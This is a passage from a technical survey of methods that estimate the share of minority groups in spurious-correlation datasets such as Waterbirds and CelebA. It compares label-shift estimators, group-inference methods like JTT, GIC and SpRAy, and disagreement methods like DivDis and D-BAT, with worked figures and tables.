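If the same classifier is instead trained on equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images, a flagged image has an 89% probability (0.8/0.9) of being conflicting, and an unflagged one has an 18% probability (0.2/1.1). If the classifier flags 13.5% of the unlabelled images and the first guess for the conflicting share is 50%, the next estimates are 27.7%, 17.0%, 12.1% and 9.7%. The estimate converges to 5%, the same answer as the adjusted count, but it is still 5.8% after ten rounds, so stopping early would leave it too high.

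EM climbs towards the maximum of the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\left[\frac{s}{s_0}\,p_i+\frac{1-s}{1-s_0}\,(1-p_i)\right].$$

Later work calls estimators that maximise this function MLLS (maximum likelihood label shift). The function is concave in *s*, so any local maximum the search finds is also a global maximum.

The probabilities have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 89% of the labelled images given a probability of 89% are conflicting. An overconfident classifier reintroduces the bias of simple counting. In the extreme case, where it gives every flagged image a probability of 1 and every other image 0, the first step changes nothing and EM returns 13.5%.

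*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) recommends EM when the classifier is well calibrated and BBSE when calibration is doubtful. The two methods led to nearly identical results in the paper's experiments, which used calibrated models. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) treats the adjusted count, EM and MLLS as members of one family and constructs an estimator, SELSE, with the smallest possible variance in that family for large samples. In experiments, SELSE's advantage was largest when unlabelled examples far outnumbered labelled ones, as is usual with group labels.

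### What has to stay the same

All these corrections assume that images within a group look the same in the labelled and unlabelled data, and that only the sizes of the groups differ. This is usually called *label shift* or *prior probability shift*, with the group as the label. Chow gives the example of two regions that may have different numbers of sick people, though the sick have similar symptoms in both. The ratio estimator requires only the weaker condition that, within each group, the classifier's scores have the same distribution in the labelled and unlabelled data.

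Suppose the FPR is 5% for landbirds in front of bamboo and 15% for landbirds in front of broadleaf forest. If the labelled data contain equal numbers of both, the measured FPR is 10%. If 80% of the unlabelled landbirds on land are in front of broadleaf forest, the FPR in the unlabelled data is 13%. With a TPR of 80% and a true share of 5%, the adjusted count gives an estimate of 9.1%.

In *Leveraging Structure for Improved Classification of Grouped Biased Data*, Zeiberg, Jain and Radivojac (2022) relax the assumption so that it has to hold only within clusters of similar examples. They cluster the labelled and unlabelled data together with k-means, a standard algorithm, and then estimate a separate share in each cluster. In the example, this would remove the error if the clusters separated bamboo from broadleaf forest. However, each cluster has fewer labelled images from which to measure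 the rates.

For the same reason, it is better to estimate the share separately for each class. Suppose the FPR is 10% for landbirds on land and 20% for waterbirds on water, and the TPR is 80% for both conflicting groups. With the class proportions of the Waterbirds training set, the pooled FPR is 12.3%. If the unlabelled data have equal numbers of each bird type and a conflicting share of 5% in both, the pooled method gives an estimate of 8.8%, while separate estimates give the correct 5% for each class. Separate estimates require class labels on the unlabelled images. Without them, one can train a classifier to recognise all four groups and use its confusion matrix to estimate the shares.

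Vaz and colleagues provide a partial test of the assumption. If it holds, the distribution of scores in the unlabelled data must be a mixture of the distributions for labelled aligned and labelled conflicting images. The test finds the best-fitting mixture and checks whether the remaining discrepancy is larger than chance would produce. The scores must take many values, because with a yes/no flag, any flagged fraction between the FPR and the TPR fits perfectly. Passing the test does not prove that the assumption holds. If the unlabelled aligned images happened to get the same scores as labelled conflicting ones, a mixture would still fit, and the estimated share would be 100%.

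### Predicting the missing labels

Two methods from 2022, *Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA) and BARACK, use a small set of group labels to predict all the others, and then run group DRO with the predicted labels. Both depend on group sizes in several places, though neither is designed to estimate the share.

SSA takes its group labels from the validation images. It uses half of these images to train a network that predicts the spurious attribute and the other half to choose that network's settings. The network also learns from its own confident predictions on the unlabelled training images. To keep the network from reinforcing its mistakes, SSA divides the training images into three parts and labels each part with a network that learned from the other two.

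Confident predictions tend to favour the large groups. In a run on CelebA with 5% of the validation labels, the unlabelled images used for training included 15,240 blond women and 906 blond men. With the same confidence threshold for every group, the network confidently labelled 15,344 blond people as women and 712 as men, so at least 104 of those labelled as women must have been men.

SSA therefore uses *adaptive thresholds*. The smallest group in the labelled data keeps a threshold of 0.95. For every other group, SSA raises the threshold until the group contributes no more images than the smallest one. In the CelebA run, this left 501 to 716 images per group and raised blond men from 0.68% to 29.5% of the examples the network learned from.

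The adaptive thresholds made the network better at finding blond men but worse at counting them. The last column of the table below is calculated from the first three using the formula for the flagged fraction, assuming the reported rates hold for the whole training set.

| Rare group | Validation labels used | Thresholds | TPR | FPR | True share of class | Share by counting predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
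| Blond men | 5% | Fixed | 67.8% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Blond men | 5% | Adaptive | 75.7% | 7.3% | 5.7% | 11.2% |
| Blond men | 10% | Fixed | 76.4% | 1.2% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Blond men | 10% | Adaptive | 83.6% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 10% | Adaptive | 96.2% | 7.9% | 5.0% | 12.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10% | Adaptive | 94.6% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 11.2% |

With fixed thresholds, the count of blond men is nearly right only because the network happens to miss about as many blond men as it wrongly labels other people as blond men. With adaptive thresholds and 5% of the labels, about six in ten of the people the network labels as blond men are women.

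Counting the labels would give a better estimate of the share of blond men than using the network. The half of the labels used for training contained 71 blond women and 4 blond men, so men made up 5.3% of the blond people, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Counting works on CelebA because its validation set has about the same proportions as its training set. It would fail on Waterbirds. The adjusted count would help little there, because using 5% of the validation set leaves only about three held-out waterbirds on water to measure the FPR with.

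BARACK, by Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), is simpler. Its basic version trains a group classifier only on the images that have group labels. The classifier also receives each image's class, so for a waterbird it only has to choose between the two waterbird groups. Leaving out the class often lowered the final worst-group accuracy by 10 points or more.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for both methods. BARACK uses the stated number of labels per group twice, once for training and once for validation.

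| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | Whole validation set | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| SSA | 20% of it | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| SSA | 10% of it | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| SSA | 5% of it | 87.1 | 86.7 |
| BARACK | 64 per group | – | 84.3 |
| BARACK | 32 per group | 89.6 | 83.8 |
| BARACK | 16 per group | 86.9 | 83.0 |
| BARACK | 8 per group | 83.0 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO (SSA's runs) | All | 89.2 | 88.5 |
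| Group DRO (BARACK's runs) | All | 90.9 | 89.3 |

The numbers of labels differ a lot on CelebA, where 5% of the validation set is 993 images and 32 per group is 256. On Waterbirds, 5% of the validation set and 8 per group both come to about 60 labels, and SSA did better than BARACK by 4 points, though BARACK's result had a standard deviation of 5.9 points across runs. JTT fell from 86.7% to 76.0% on Waterbirds when its settings were chosen using only 5% of the validation labels.

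The labels are more useful for predicting groups than for training on directly. With 8 labels per group on CelebA, BARACK reached 81.1%, while group DRO trained on only the labelled images reached 56.9%.

BARACK's labelled sets contain equal numbers from each group, so they can't be used to estimate the groups' shares. Building them also takes more labelling than their size suggests. Finding 32 waterbirds on land in the training set would mean labelling about 640 of its 1,113 waterbirds. That search would yield a good estimate of the share, 32 in 640, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Sohoni and colleagues note that one can instead label an ordinary random sample and discard the surplus from the larger groups. Discarding the surplus made little difference to accuracy, but the share has to be estimated from the sample as it was before discarding.

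Errors in the predicted group sizes affect BARACK's second stage, which samples equally from each predicted group and uses the $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ adjustment from group DRO, with the predicted size as $n_g$. If the classifier predicted that 12% of waterbirds were on land instead of 5%, $n_g$ would rise from 56 to about 134 and the adjustment would shrink by about a third.

Sohoni and colleagues prove that the worst group's excess loss is at most on the order of

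$$\frac{r}{q_{\min}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{q_{\min}\,n}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where *r* is the group classifier's highest error rate on any group, $q_{\min}$ the smallest group's share of the dataset and *n* the number of training images. On Waterbirds with 32 labels per group, *r* was 8.5% and $q_{\min}$ is 1.2%, so the first term is about 7, which is too large to guarantee anything. In practice, worst-group accuracy was only 1.3 points below that of group DRO with every label.

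They suggest that the classifier's mistakes do little harm because they are close to random within each group. To check, they randomly flipped enough of the true labels to match the classifier's error rates. Group DRO did about equally well with these labels in most settings. So group DRO, at least, can tolerate predictions that overstate a small group's size by a factor of two, though it doesn't set its weights directly from the share. Worst-off DRO, another method for partly labelled data, doesn't predict the missing labels.

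### When the attribute is known and the class is not

Some recent models cover the reverse case, where the attribute is recorded in both datasets but the class is missing from the target data. For example, a hospital may know its patients' ages but not yet their diagnoses.

*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* assumes that, for a given class and attribute, all other features have the same distribution in both datasets. The proportions of the class–attribute combinations may change. The paper models this change by *exponential tilting*: for class *y* and attribute *a*, the ratio of target to labelled density is

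$$\exp(\alpha_y+\beta_y\,a).$$

With two classes and two backgrounds, this gives four free parameters, so each group can grow or shrink by its own factor. The model restricts these factors only if the attribute has more than two values.

The first step in estimation is to fit a logistic regression on the labelled data that predicts the class from all the features, including the background. The second step is to choose the αs and βs that best explain which images belong to the labelled dataset and which to the target dataset. The fitted ratios then give the proportions in the target data.

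The Waterbirds experiment used the labelled training set and 6,993 target images, 22.2% of which show waterbirds. Applying the fitted ratios to the labelled images gave an estimated waterbird share of 21.2% (95% confidence interval 19.8% to 26.0%). Averaging the corrected class probabilities of the target images gave 24.1% (interval 21.7% to 25.4%). Ignoring the shift gave 31.6%.

These are estimates of the class share. The fitted model also gives the four group shares, and therefore the mix rate, but the paper does not report them. The estimated total number of waterbirds could be accurate even if the estimates for land and water were wrong in opposite directions. The experiment also provides little evidence about small minorities, because the target mix rate was about 50%.

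The parameters are identifiable only if both classes are possible at every combination of features in the labelled data and, within each background, the other features help to predict the class. Complete correlation between background and class violates the first condition, because the background determines the class.

Asiaee and Aryan make the same assumption about features but do not model how the proportions change. They split the data by demographic attribute, such as race or sex, and use EM or BBSE to estimate the share of positive examples in each part. This requires the attribute for every target example. Because the assumption is symmetric in class and attribute, the same procedure can instead split the data by class and estimate the share of each attribute value. Applied to Waterbirds, where the attribute is the background, this is the class-by-class method described above.

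Their experiments measure fairness instead of errors in the estimated prevalences. On Adult, a census dataset resampled so that the assumption holds, they changed the prevalences in two demographic groups to 8% and 45%. Their method reduced the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 21.6 to 0.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the prevalence estimates were accurate, because one can equalise those rates without knowing the prevalences. On synthetic data, a baseline that only adjusted each group's decision threshold reduced the difference to 2.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the full method.

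## How is the share estimated when no example has a group label?

Several methods sort examples into inferred groups using only their class labels. Each splits every class in two, based on a difference in how a classifier behaves on aligned and conflicting examples. The fraction of a class that falls in the part expected to contain the conflicting examples is an estimate of the minority group's share of that class. The methods were not designed to estimate shares, and their papers rarely report the sizes of the inferred groups, so most of the estimates below are calculated from published detection rates.

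### Errors of a briefly trained classifier

JTT, the 2021 method described earlier, adds extra copies of the training images that a briefly trained first network misclassifies. If that network has learned to rely on the background, most of the images it misclassifies should be conflicting ones.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* gives a formula for how many. Suppose that the network predicts the class suggested by the background with probability 1 − ε, whatever the bird. It then gets conflicting images wrong at a rate of 1 − ε and aligned ones at a rate of ε. If a fraction *s* of the images is conflicting, the fraction of mistakes that are conflicting is

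$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,s}{(1-\varepsilon)\,s+\varepsilon\,(1-s)}.$$

With *s* at 5% and ε at 2%, this is 72%, about 14 times the conflicting images' share of the data. The denominator is the network's overall error rate, 6.8%. The 5% can't be recovered from the error rate alone, because the same error rate fits any share of conflicting images from zero (if ε is 6.8%) to 6.8% (if ε is zero).

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' error set contained about 260 images, or 5.4% of the training data. This is close to the true mix rate of 5.0%, but a breakdown by group shows that the match is luck. The counts follow from the precision, recall and enrichment reported in their paper.

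| Group | Training images | Images in the error set | Fraction of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 0.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 69 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 13% |

The error set misses about half of the conflicting images and includes a similar number of aligned ones, but these mistakes don't cancel within each class. The set contains 2% of landbirds and 17% of waterbirds, while the true share of conflicting images is 5% in both classes. Liu and colleagues suggest that waterbirds on water are overrepresented because waterbirds are the rarer class, so the network tends to misclassify them whatever the background.

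CelebA has the same problem in a more extreme form. Men make up 5.7% of its blond people, but counting the errors would suggest about half, because the error set includes roughly half of blond women as well as 95% of blond men.

The count also depends on when the first network stops training, and the error set itself doesn't indicate the right time to stop. A network that trains for long enough fits every image, leaving the error set empty. On Waterbirds, JTT's final worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes, and lower when it trained for fewer or more.

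Some mistakes also have causes other than the spurious attribute. In the version of Colored MNIST that Han and Zou use, the colour conflicts with the label in 20% of training images, and 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong. A classifier that followed only the colour would get 20% of the images wrong, while one that followed only the digit's shape would get 25% wrong. That 25% could just as easily be mistaken for a minority's share, although it has nothing to do with colour.

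### Making the first classifier more biased

If mistakes unrelated to the background are the problem, one remedy is to make the first classifier rely on the background more heavily. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, do this by removing information about the class from its input. Their method, PPA, works on image features from CLIP and has five steps:

1. Compute CLIP's representation of each class name in a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird", and remove the corresponding directions from every image's features.
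2. Train a linear classifier on what is left, with a correction that stops it from favouring the more common class.
3. Split each class into the images that this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong.
4. Train another linear classifier, on the full features, to predict the inferred groups. During training, add $\tau\ln\hat\beta_g$ to the score of each inferred group *g*, where $\hat\beta_g$ is that group's fraction of the data and τ is a setting near 1.
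5. Add together the weights for the groups in each class, which gives a classifier for the classes.

The fourth step, a prior correction, cancels the advantage of large groups and accounts for much of the method's success. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent with a small CLIP model.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 |
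| Inferred groups, no prior correction | 54.4 | 29.4 | 86.2 |
| Prior correction, no removal of class information | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Prior correction with true groups | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

PPA does not need the true shares for this, because the groups it predicts in step 4 are the inferred ones, whose sizes can be counted exactly. The correction can therefore work well even if those sizes are far from the true ones, as long as the inferred groups separate aligned from conflicting images reasonably well.

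The inferred sizes seem to be wrong. On the Waterbirds training set, PPA found 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land with a precision of 44.3%, which means it identified about 102 images as minority. The paper's definition of precision doesn't make clear whether these images come from both classes or only from waterbirds. If they come from both, at most 57 are landbirds, so the inferred minority share is at most 1.5% of landbirds. If they are all waterbirds, the share is 9.1% of waterbirds. In either case, the inferred share for one class is far from the true 5%. With the same CLIP model, JTT found 44 of the 56 but had a precision of only 24.1%.

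*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026) also splits each class by the classifier's mistakes, but keeps the split in the finished model. Its *neural classification tree* starts with one output per class, then divides each output into an "easy" leaf for the training images that the network classified correctly and a "hard" leaf for the others. The method then retrains the network to predict the leaves, and can repeat the division. The finished model assigns each new image to a leaf, which gives both a class and a guess at the group.

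After one division, the hard landbird leaf received 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the easy one kept 92.3% of landbirds on land. The remaining 7.7% of landbirds on land could be in the hard landbird leaf or in either waterbird leaf, so these rates give only a range for the inferred share:

| Class | Minority in the hard leaf | Majority in the easy leaf | Inferred share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
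| Landbirds | 82.2% | 92.3% | 4.1% to 11.4% | 5.0% |
| Waterbirds | 74.4% | 89.5% | 3.7% to 13.7% | 5.0% |
| Blond people | 73.3% | 74.2% | 4.2% to 28.5% | 5.7% |

The ranges assume the same proportions as in the training data. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* warns that when groups are very unequal in size, misrouting a small fraction of images can leave a hard leaf with more majority images than minority ones.

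### Fragile predictions after training

Once a network has fitted every training image, its mistakes no longer distinguish the groups. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes checking instead whether blurring an image changes the network's prediction. A network that follows the background has to memorise the conflicting images. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the general colour and layout, so it should change the predictions for memorised images more often.

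The procedure is to run each training image through the finished network twice, once as it is and once blurred, and flag it if the predicted class changes. It involves no stopping time and no threshold. On Waterbirds, Kumar used a blur spanning about a tenth of the image's width and flagged 462 images:

| Group | Training images | Flagged | Fraction of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 256 | 7.3% |
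| Landbirds on water | 184 | 130 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 39 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 37 | 3.5% |

The method flags minority images at roughly ten or more times the rate of majority images, but 293 of the 462 flagged images are majority images. Counting the flags gives a minority share of 10.5% for landbirds (386 of 3,682) and 6.8% for waterbirds (76 of 1,113), while the true share is 5% in both.

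The adjusted count from the previous section would remove this error, but it requires the true and false positive rates, which are known here only because Waterbirds has group labels. With the landbirds' own rates, the correction gives exactly 5.0%. If only waterbirds had group labels, using the waterbirds' rates for landbirds would give 10.6%, no better than the raw count. Using the landbirds' rates for waterbirds gives a share slightly below zero. The two false positive rates differ by 3.8 percentage points, which is most of the share being estimated.

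Kumar used only one dataset, one training run and one amount of blur. A stronger blur would presumably change more predictions and so raise the count.

### Partitions that break invariance

EIIL, another method from 2021, searches for a partition of the training data instead of starting from a list of mistakes. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* describes it as looking for the partition that most strongly violates an invariance condition. Roughly, the condition is that a given prediction should be equally reliable in every part of the data.

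A classifier that uses only the background on Waterbirds predicts "waterbird" for the 1,241 images with water, and is right for about 85% of them. If a partition puts all the aligned images in one part and all the conflicting ones in the other, the same prediction is always right in the first part and always wrong in the second. No partition could violate the condition more, and the conflicting part would contain 5.0% of the images, which is exactly the mix rate.

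If the classifier also uses the bird, EIIL's search tends to separate the classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes, whatever caused them. The estimated share then has the same weakness as JTT's. Liu and colleagues note the similarity between the two methods, and Han and Zou describe EIIL's performance as unstable when the spurious correlation is hard to learn.

### Contrast with a second dataset

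GIC, the 2024 method of Han and Zou, addresses this weakness by using a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions. A spurious attribute should predict the class well in the training data and less well, or at least differently, in the comparison data. The bird itself should predict the class equally well in both. GIC trains a small classifier to output an attribute value $\hat a$ for each image by minimising

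$$H(y,\hat a)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat a)\right).$$

The first term, a cross-entropy, is small when the attribute predicts the class *y* in the training data. The second term, weighted by γ, measures how much the relation between attribute and class differs between the datasets.

In Waterbirds, 85% of images with water show waterbirds in the training set, but only 22% do in the validation set, which Han and Zou use for comparison. The proportions barely differ in CelebA, where 24.2% of women are blond in the training set and 25.2% in the validation set, compared with 2.0% and 2.2% of men. GIC still improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Han and Zou think that when the second term carries little information, the classifier still tends to learn the spurious attribute because networks learn such attributes early. Making the proportions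 in the training and comparison sets differ more improved the results further.

If no suitable second dataset exists, GIC builds one by oversampling the images an ordinary classifier gets wrong. Like JTT, GIC then uses the classifier's mistakes as a signal, but it does not treat every mistake as a minority image.

GIC found more than 60% of minority examples on all four benchmarks and more than 80% on three of them, including CelebA. On CelebA, 91.7% of its mistakes were women, typically with short hair, whom it misclassified as men, and the rest were men whom it misclassified as women. If the same ratio holds among blond people and GIC finds 80% of the blond men, it would miss about 280 men and wrongly add about 3,070 women. The inferred share of men would then be 17%, three times the true share. Han and Zou point out that when a method resamples the groups, the women wrongly included among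 blond men can worsen the imbalance.

### Clusters of features and heatmaps

Another approach is to look for groups by clustering. GEORGE, a method from 2020, clusters the features from an ordinarily trained network, then applies robust training to the clusters. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* lists GEORGE's worst-group accuracy as 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ordinary training.

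*Spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), from 2019, clusters explanations of the network's decisions. For each image, it computes a heatmap of how much each part of the image, or each internal feature, contributed to the prediction. It links similar heatmaps in a graph, then uses the graph to give each image a few coordinates that place it near images with similar explanations. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect a misleading cue. *ExMap* also clusters heatmaps.

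Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on small datasets, most of them with 1,000 images and a 2% minority in one or both classes. In Squares, a synthetic dataset, the class is the brightness of a small square and the misleading cue is the brightness of the background. The other misleading cues in the table are the opacity of a watermark added to celebrity photographs, the tint of tissue images from two hospitals (Camelyon17), and the size of ovarian follicles. The numbers of correct images are calculated from the reported accuracies.

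| Rare group | True size | SpRAy's size | Correct images in SpRAy's group | True share of class | SpRAy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: dark on dark | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Squares: bright on bright | 10 | 11 | 9 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Squares, second version: bright on dark | 10 | 9 | 9 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
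| Tumour, first hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Tumour, second hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Large immature follicles | 125 | 92 | 70 | 23.8% | 17.5% |
| Small growing follicles | 114 | 145 | 92 | 14.7% | 18.7% |

The paper is inconsistent about the follicles. Its description of the dataset includes 459 large growing ones, and its SpRAy results include 660.

Label accuracy for minority groups fell as low as 20%, with only 6 of 30 images correct in one group. Several of the estimated shares are still close to the true shares. For example, in the group of smiling people with a faint watermark, SpRAy wrongly included five images and missed three, so the total was off by only two.

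These results are better than a practitioner could expect, because Delzer and Bender had built most of the datasets and knew what they were looking for. They drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings, since automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. They doubt that someone who did not know the cue and its distribution could reproduce the results. Even with this knowledge, they got no usable labels for either version of a task with hair colour as the class and gender as the cue, for one version of the watermark task, or for the healthy tissue in one version of Camelyon17.

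SpRAy sometimes clustered images by features other than the one that defines the group of interest. It grouped some of the tissue images by a black bar across the picture, and the hair-colour images by background colour. Even a perfect measurement of such a cluster's size might not help estimate the group's share.

Delzer and Bender suggest that automatic clustering failed because the groups' sizes were so unequal. For example, suppose that 95% of the images in a class have values around 0 on some feature and 5% have values around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A cut at 2 would separate the groups well. But k-means with two clusters minimises the squared distances to the cluster centres, and splitting the large group reduces these the most. It therefore cuts at about 0.6 and assigns 31% of the images to the smaller cluster. A method that also fits the clusters' sizes could recover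 the 5%, but only if it assumes the right shape for each group.

### Why rough groups are good enough for training

Kumar's flags overestimate the share among landbirds by a factor of two, but they still work well for rebalancing. He trained a new network, sampling equally often from each of the four inferred groups (flagged and unflagged images of each bird type). Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups.

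The sampling weights explain most of this. Landbirds on water make up 34% of the flagged landbirds and 1.6% of the unflagged ones, so sampling both sets equally often raises their effective share of landbirds from 5% to about 18%. The effective share of waterbirds on land rises to about 26%. Both shares are well below the 50% that sampling with true group labels would give. In the earlier two-cue example, however, any share above 10% was enough to stop the predictor from relying on the background.

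The group accuracies are consistent with this account. Accuracy on landbirds on water, where the boost was smaller, rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% using the true groups. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

Training only requires that conflicting images be much more common among the flagged images than among the others, but estimating the share requires the exact number of false positives. Among Kumar's landbirds, each percentage point of error in the assumed false positive rate changes the corrected estimate by about 1.5 points.

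False alarms can help training. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from JTT's error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because the extra copies of those images had helped to balance the classes. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the choice of images within each group mattered little.

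Han and Zou found something similar with a training method that blends pairs of images from different groups. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 89.4% with the groups GIC inferred and 89.3% with the true ones. They suggest that a short-haired woman in the inferred group of blond men may be more useful than a long-haired man, because blending is meant to break the link between blond hair and features typical of women.

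Good results in training are therefore weak evidence that the inferred groups have the right size or members. On Delzer and Bender's watermark task, an extreme case, Group DRO reached 4.8% on the worst group with the true labels and 40.8% with SpRAy's labels, which included the group that was only 20% correct. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to unreliable model selection, since each minority group had only two validation images.

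### Group labels in the validation data

Many methods that infer groups without labels still use group labels to choose their settings. JTT, EIIL and GIC all choose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels, although Han and Zou's main comparison lists them as using no group labels in training or validation. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* classes JTT and EIIL as using validation group labels. PPA also selects its models by worst-group validation accuracy on every benchmark that has a validation set.

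This matters more in some cases than in others. On CelebA, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 81.1% to 40.6% when Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy instead. When GIC was combined with blending, worst-group accuracy without early stopping fell from 89.4% to 86.9% on CelebA and from 86.3% to 80.1% on Waterbirds.

The neural classification tree avoids these labels by choosing its settings based on the lowest accuracy among the groups it infers. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result still benefits from the evenly split validation set, an advantage the CelebA result lacks.

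On CelebA, counting these validation labels gives a much better estimate of the share than JTT's errors do. Men are 182 of the 3,056 blond people, or 6.0%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

If the validation set has different group proportions from the training set, as in Waterbirds, its labels could in principle still supply the rates for an adjusted count. This is risky for methods that depend on how a network has fitted its training images. Kumar's flags detect memorisation, and the network has not memorised the validation images, so blurring may change its predictions for them at quite different rates than for training images. Reliable rates for such methods would have to come from group labels on training images.

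With a few such labels, flags can make the estimate more precise. Someone could label a random sample of the flagged images in a class and another of the unflagged images, then average the fractions of conflicting images in the two samples, weighted by the total numbers of flagged and unflagged images in the class. This estimate is unbiased however poor the flags are. For Kumar's landbirds, labelling 30 flagged and 70 unflagged images would give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 100 images chosen at random.

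## What mix rate do disagreement methods assume, and can they detect it?

Methods that infer groups from labelled data rely on examples where two features, such as the bird and the background, conflict. If the features are completely correlated, there are no such examples, so even unlimited labelled data cannot show which feature the labels refer to.

*Disagreement methods* try to learn both cues by training two classifiers that agree on the labelled data and differ on unlabelled target data, where the cues sometimes conflict. They then use a few labels to choose which classifier to keep. The right amount of disagreement depends on the target data's mix rate, and the three main methods make different assumptions about that rate.

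### Training two classifiers and choosing one

*Diversify and Disambiguate* illustrates the idea with cows photographed on grass and camels photographed on sand. Given both an animal classifier and a background classifier, a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to tell them apart. The paper's method, DivDis, trains one network with a shared body and two output layers, or *heads*. Both heads learn to predict the labels, while an extra loss keeps their predictions on the target data from matching. Someone then labels a few target images, usually those on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets more of them right.

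The extra loss is needed because separately trained networks tend to learn the same cue. On Waterbirds-CC, the complete-correlation version of Waterbirds, the better of two separately trained networks reached 36.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 82.4% for DivDis.

The mix rate affects how many labels the choice requires. Suppose that one head follows the bird perfectly and the other follows the background. They differ only on conflicting images, so one labelled conflicting image settles the matter. A random sample has a 95% chance of including one after 5 labels at a mix rate of 50%, but only after 29 labels at 10%. *Diversify and Disambiguate* proves a more cautious bound that also covers imperfect heads. To pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to label

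$$m=\frac{2\,(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random target images, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two perfect heads, Δ equals the mix rate. For 95% certainty, the bound is then about 35 labels at a mix rate of 50% and about 880 at 10%.

One can largely avoid this problem by labelling the images on which the heads differ most. In the MNIST–CIFAR experiment, where each image joins a digit to a vehicle, one such label was enough to choose between the heads. One can sometimes choose without new labels by looking at heatmaps of what each head relies on. In this experiment, one head's heatmap covered the digit and the other's covered the vehicle.

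### Three ways to measure disagreement

For an image $x$, let $p_1(y\mid x)$ and $p_2(y\mid x)$ be the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class $y$, where $y$ is 0 or 1.

DivDis makes the two sets of predictions *statistically independent*, so that knowing one classifier's answer is no help in guessing the other's. Its loss is the mutual information

$$L_{\mathrm{MI}}=\sum_{a,b}\hat p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{\hat p(a,b)}{\hat p_1(a)\,\hat p_2(b)},$$

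where $\hat p(a,b)$ is the average of $p_1(a\mid x)\,p_2(b\mid x)$ over the target data, and $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the classifiers' overall class proportions. A classifier that gives every target image the same answer is also independent of any other. To rule this out, DivDis can add a second penalty when a head's class proportions stray from an assumed set, usually those of the labelled data. This penalty added 4.9 points to DivDis's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and 3.9 points on MultiNLI-CC.

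D-BAT, the method that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced, encourages disagreement on *every* target image. For each one it adds the loss

$$-\ln\big[p_1(0\mid x)\,p_2(1\mid x)+p_1(1\mid x)\,p_2(0\mid x)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the classifiers give different answers. D-BAT trains the first classifier in the ordinary way, then trains the second to fit the labels and disagree with the first, with a weight α on the disagreement. The reasoning comes from domain adaptation theory. The correct labels for the target data are unknown, but if they match the output of some classifier that also fits the labelled data, the first classifier's error rate on the target data is at most its rate of disagreement there with the most different classifier that fits.

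ACE, by Daniels and colleagues, encourages disagreement on only some of the target images. The user supplies a lower bound $\bar r_g$ on the share of the target data that belongs to each conflicting group $g$. For a batch of $N$ target images, training then proceeds as follows:

1. Score each image for each conflicting group by multiplying the two heads' probabilities. The score for "landbird on water", for example, is the first head's probability of landbird times the second head's probability of water.
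2. Select the $k_g=\lfloor N\bar r_g\rfloor$ images with the highest score for each group.
3. Train both heads as if the selected images really belonged to that group, and ignore the disagreement on all other target images.

The loss for one group is

$$\frac{1}{k_g}\sum_{x\in\mathrm{top}\text{-}k_g}\big[-\ln p_1(g_1\mid x)-\ln p_2(g_2\mid x)\big],$$

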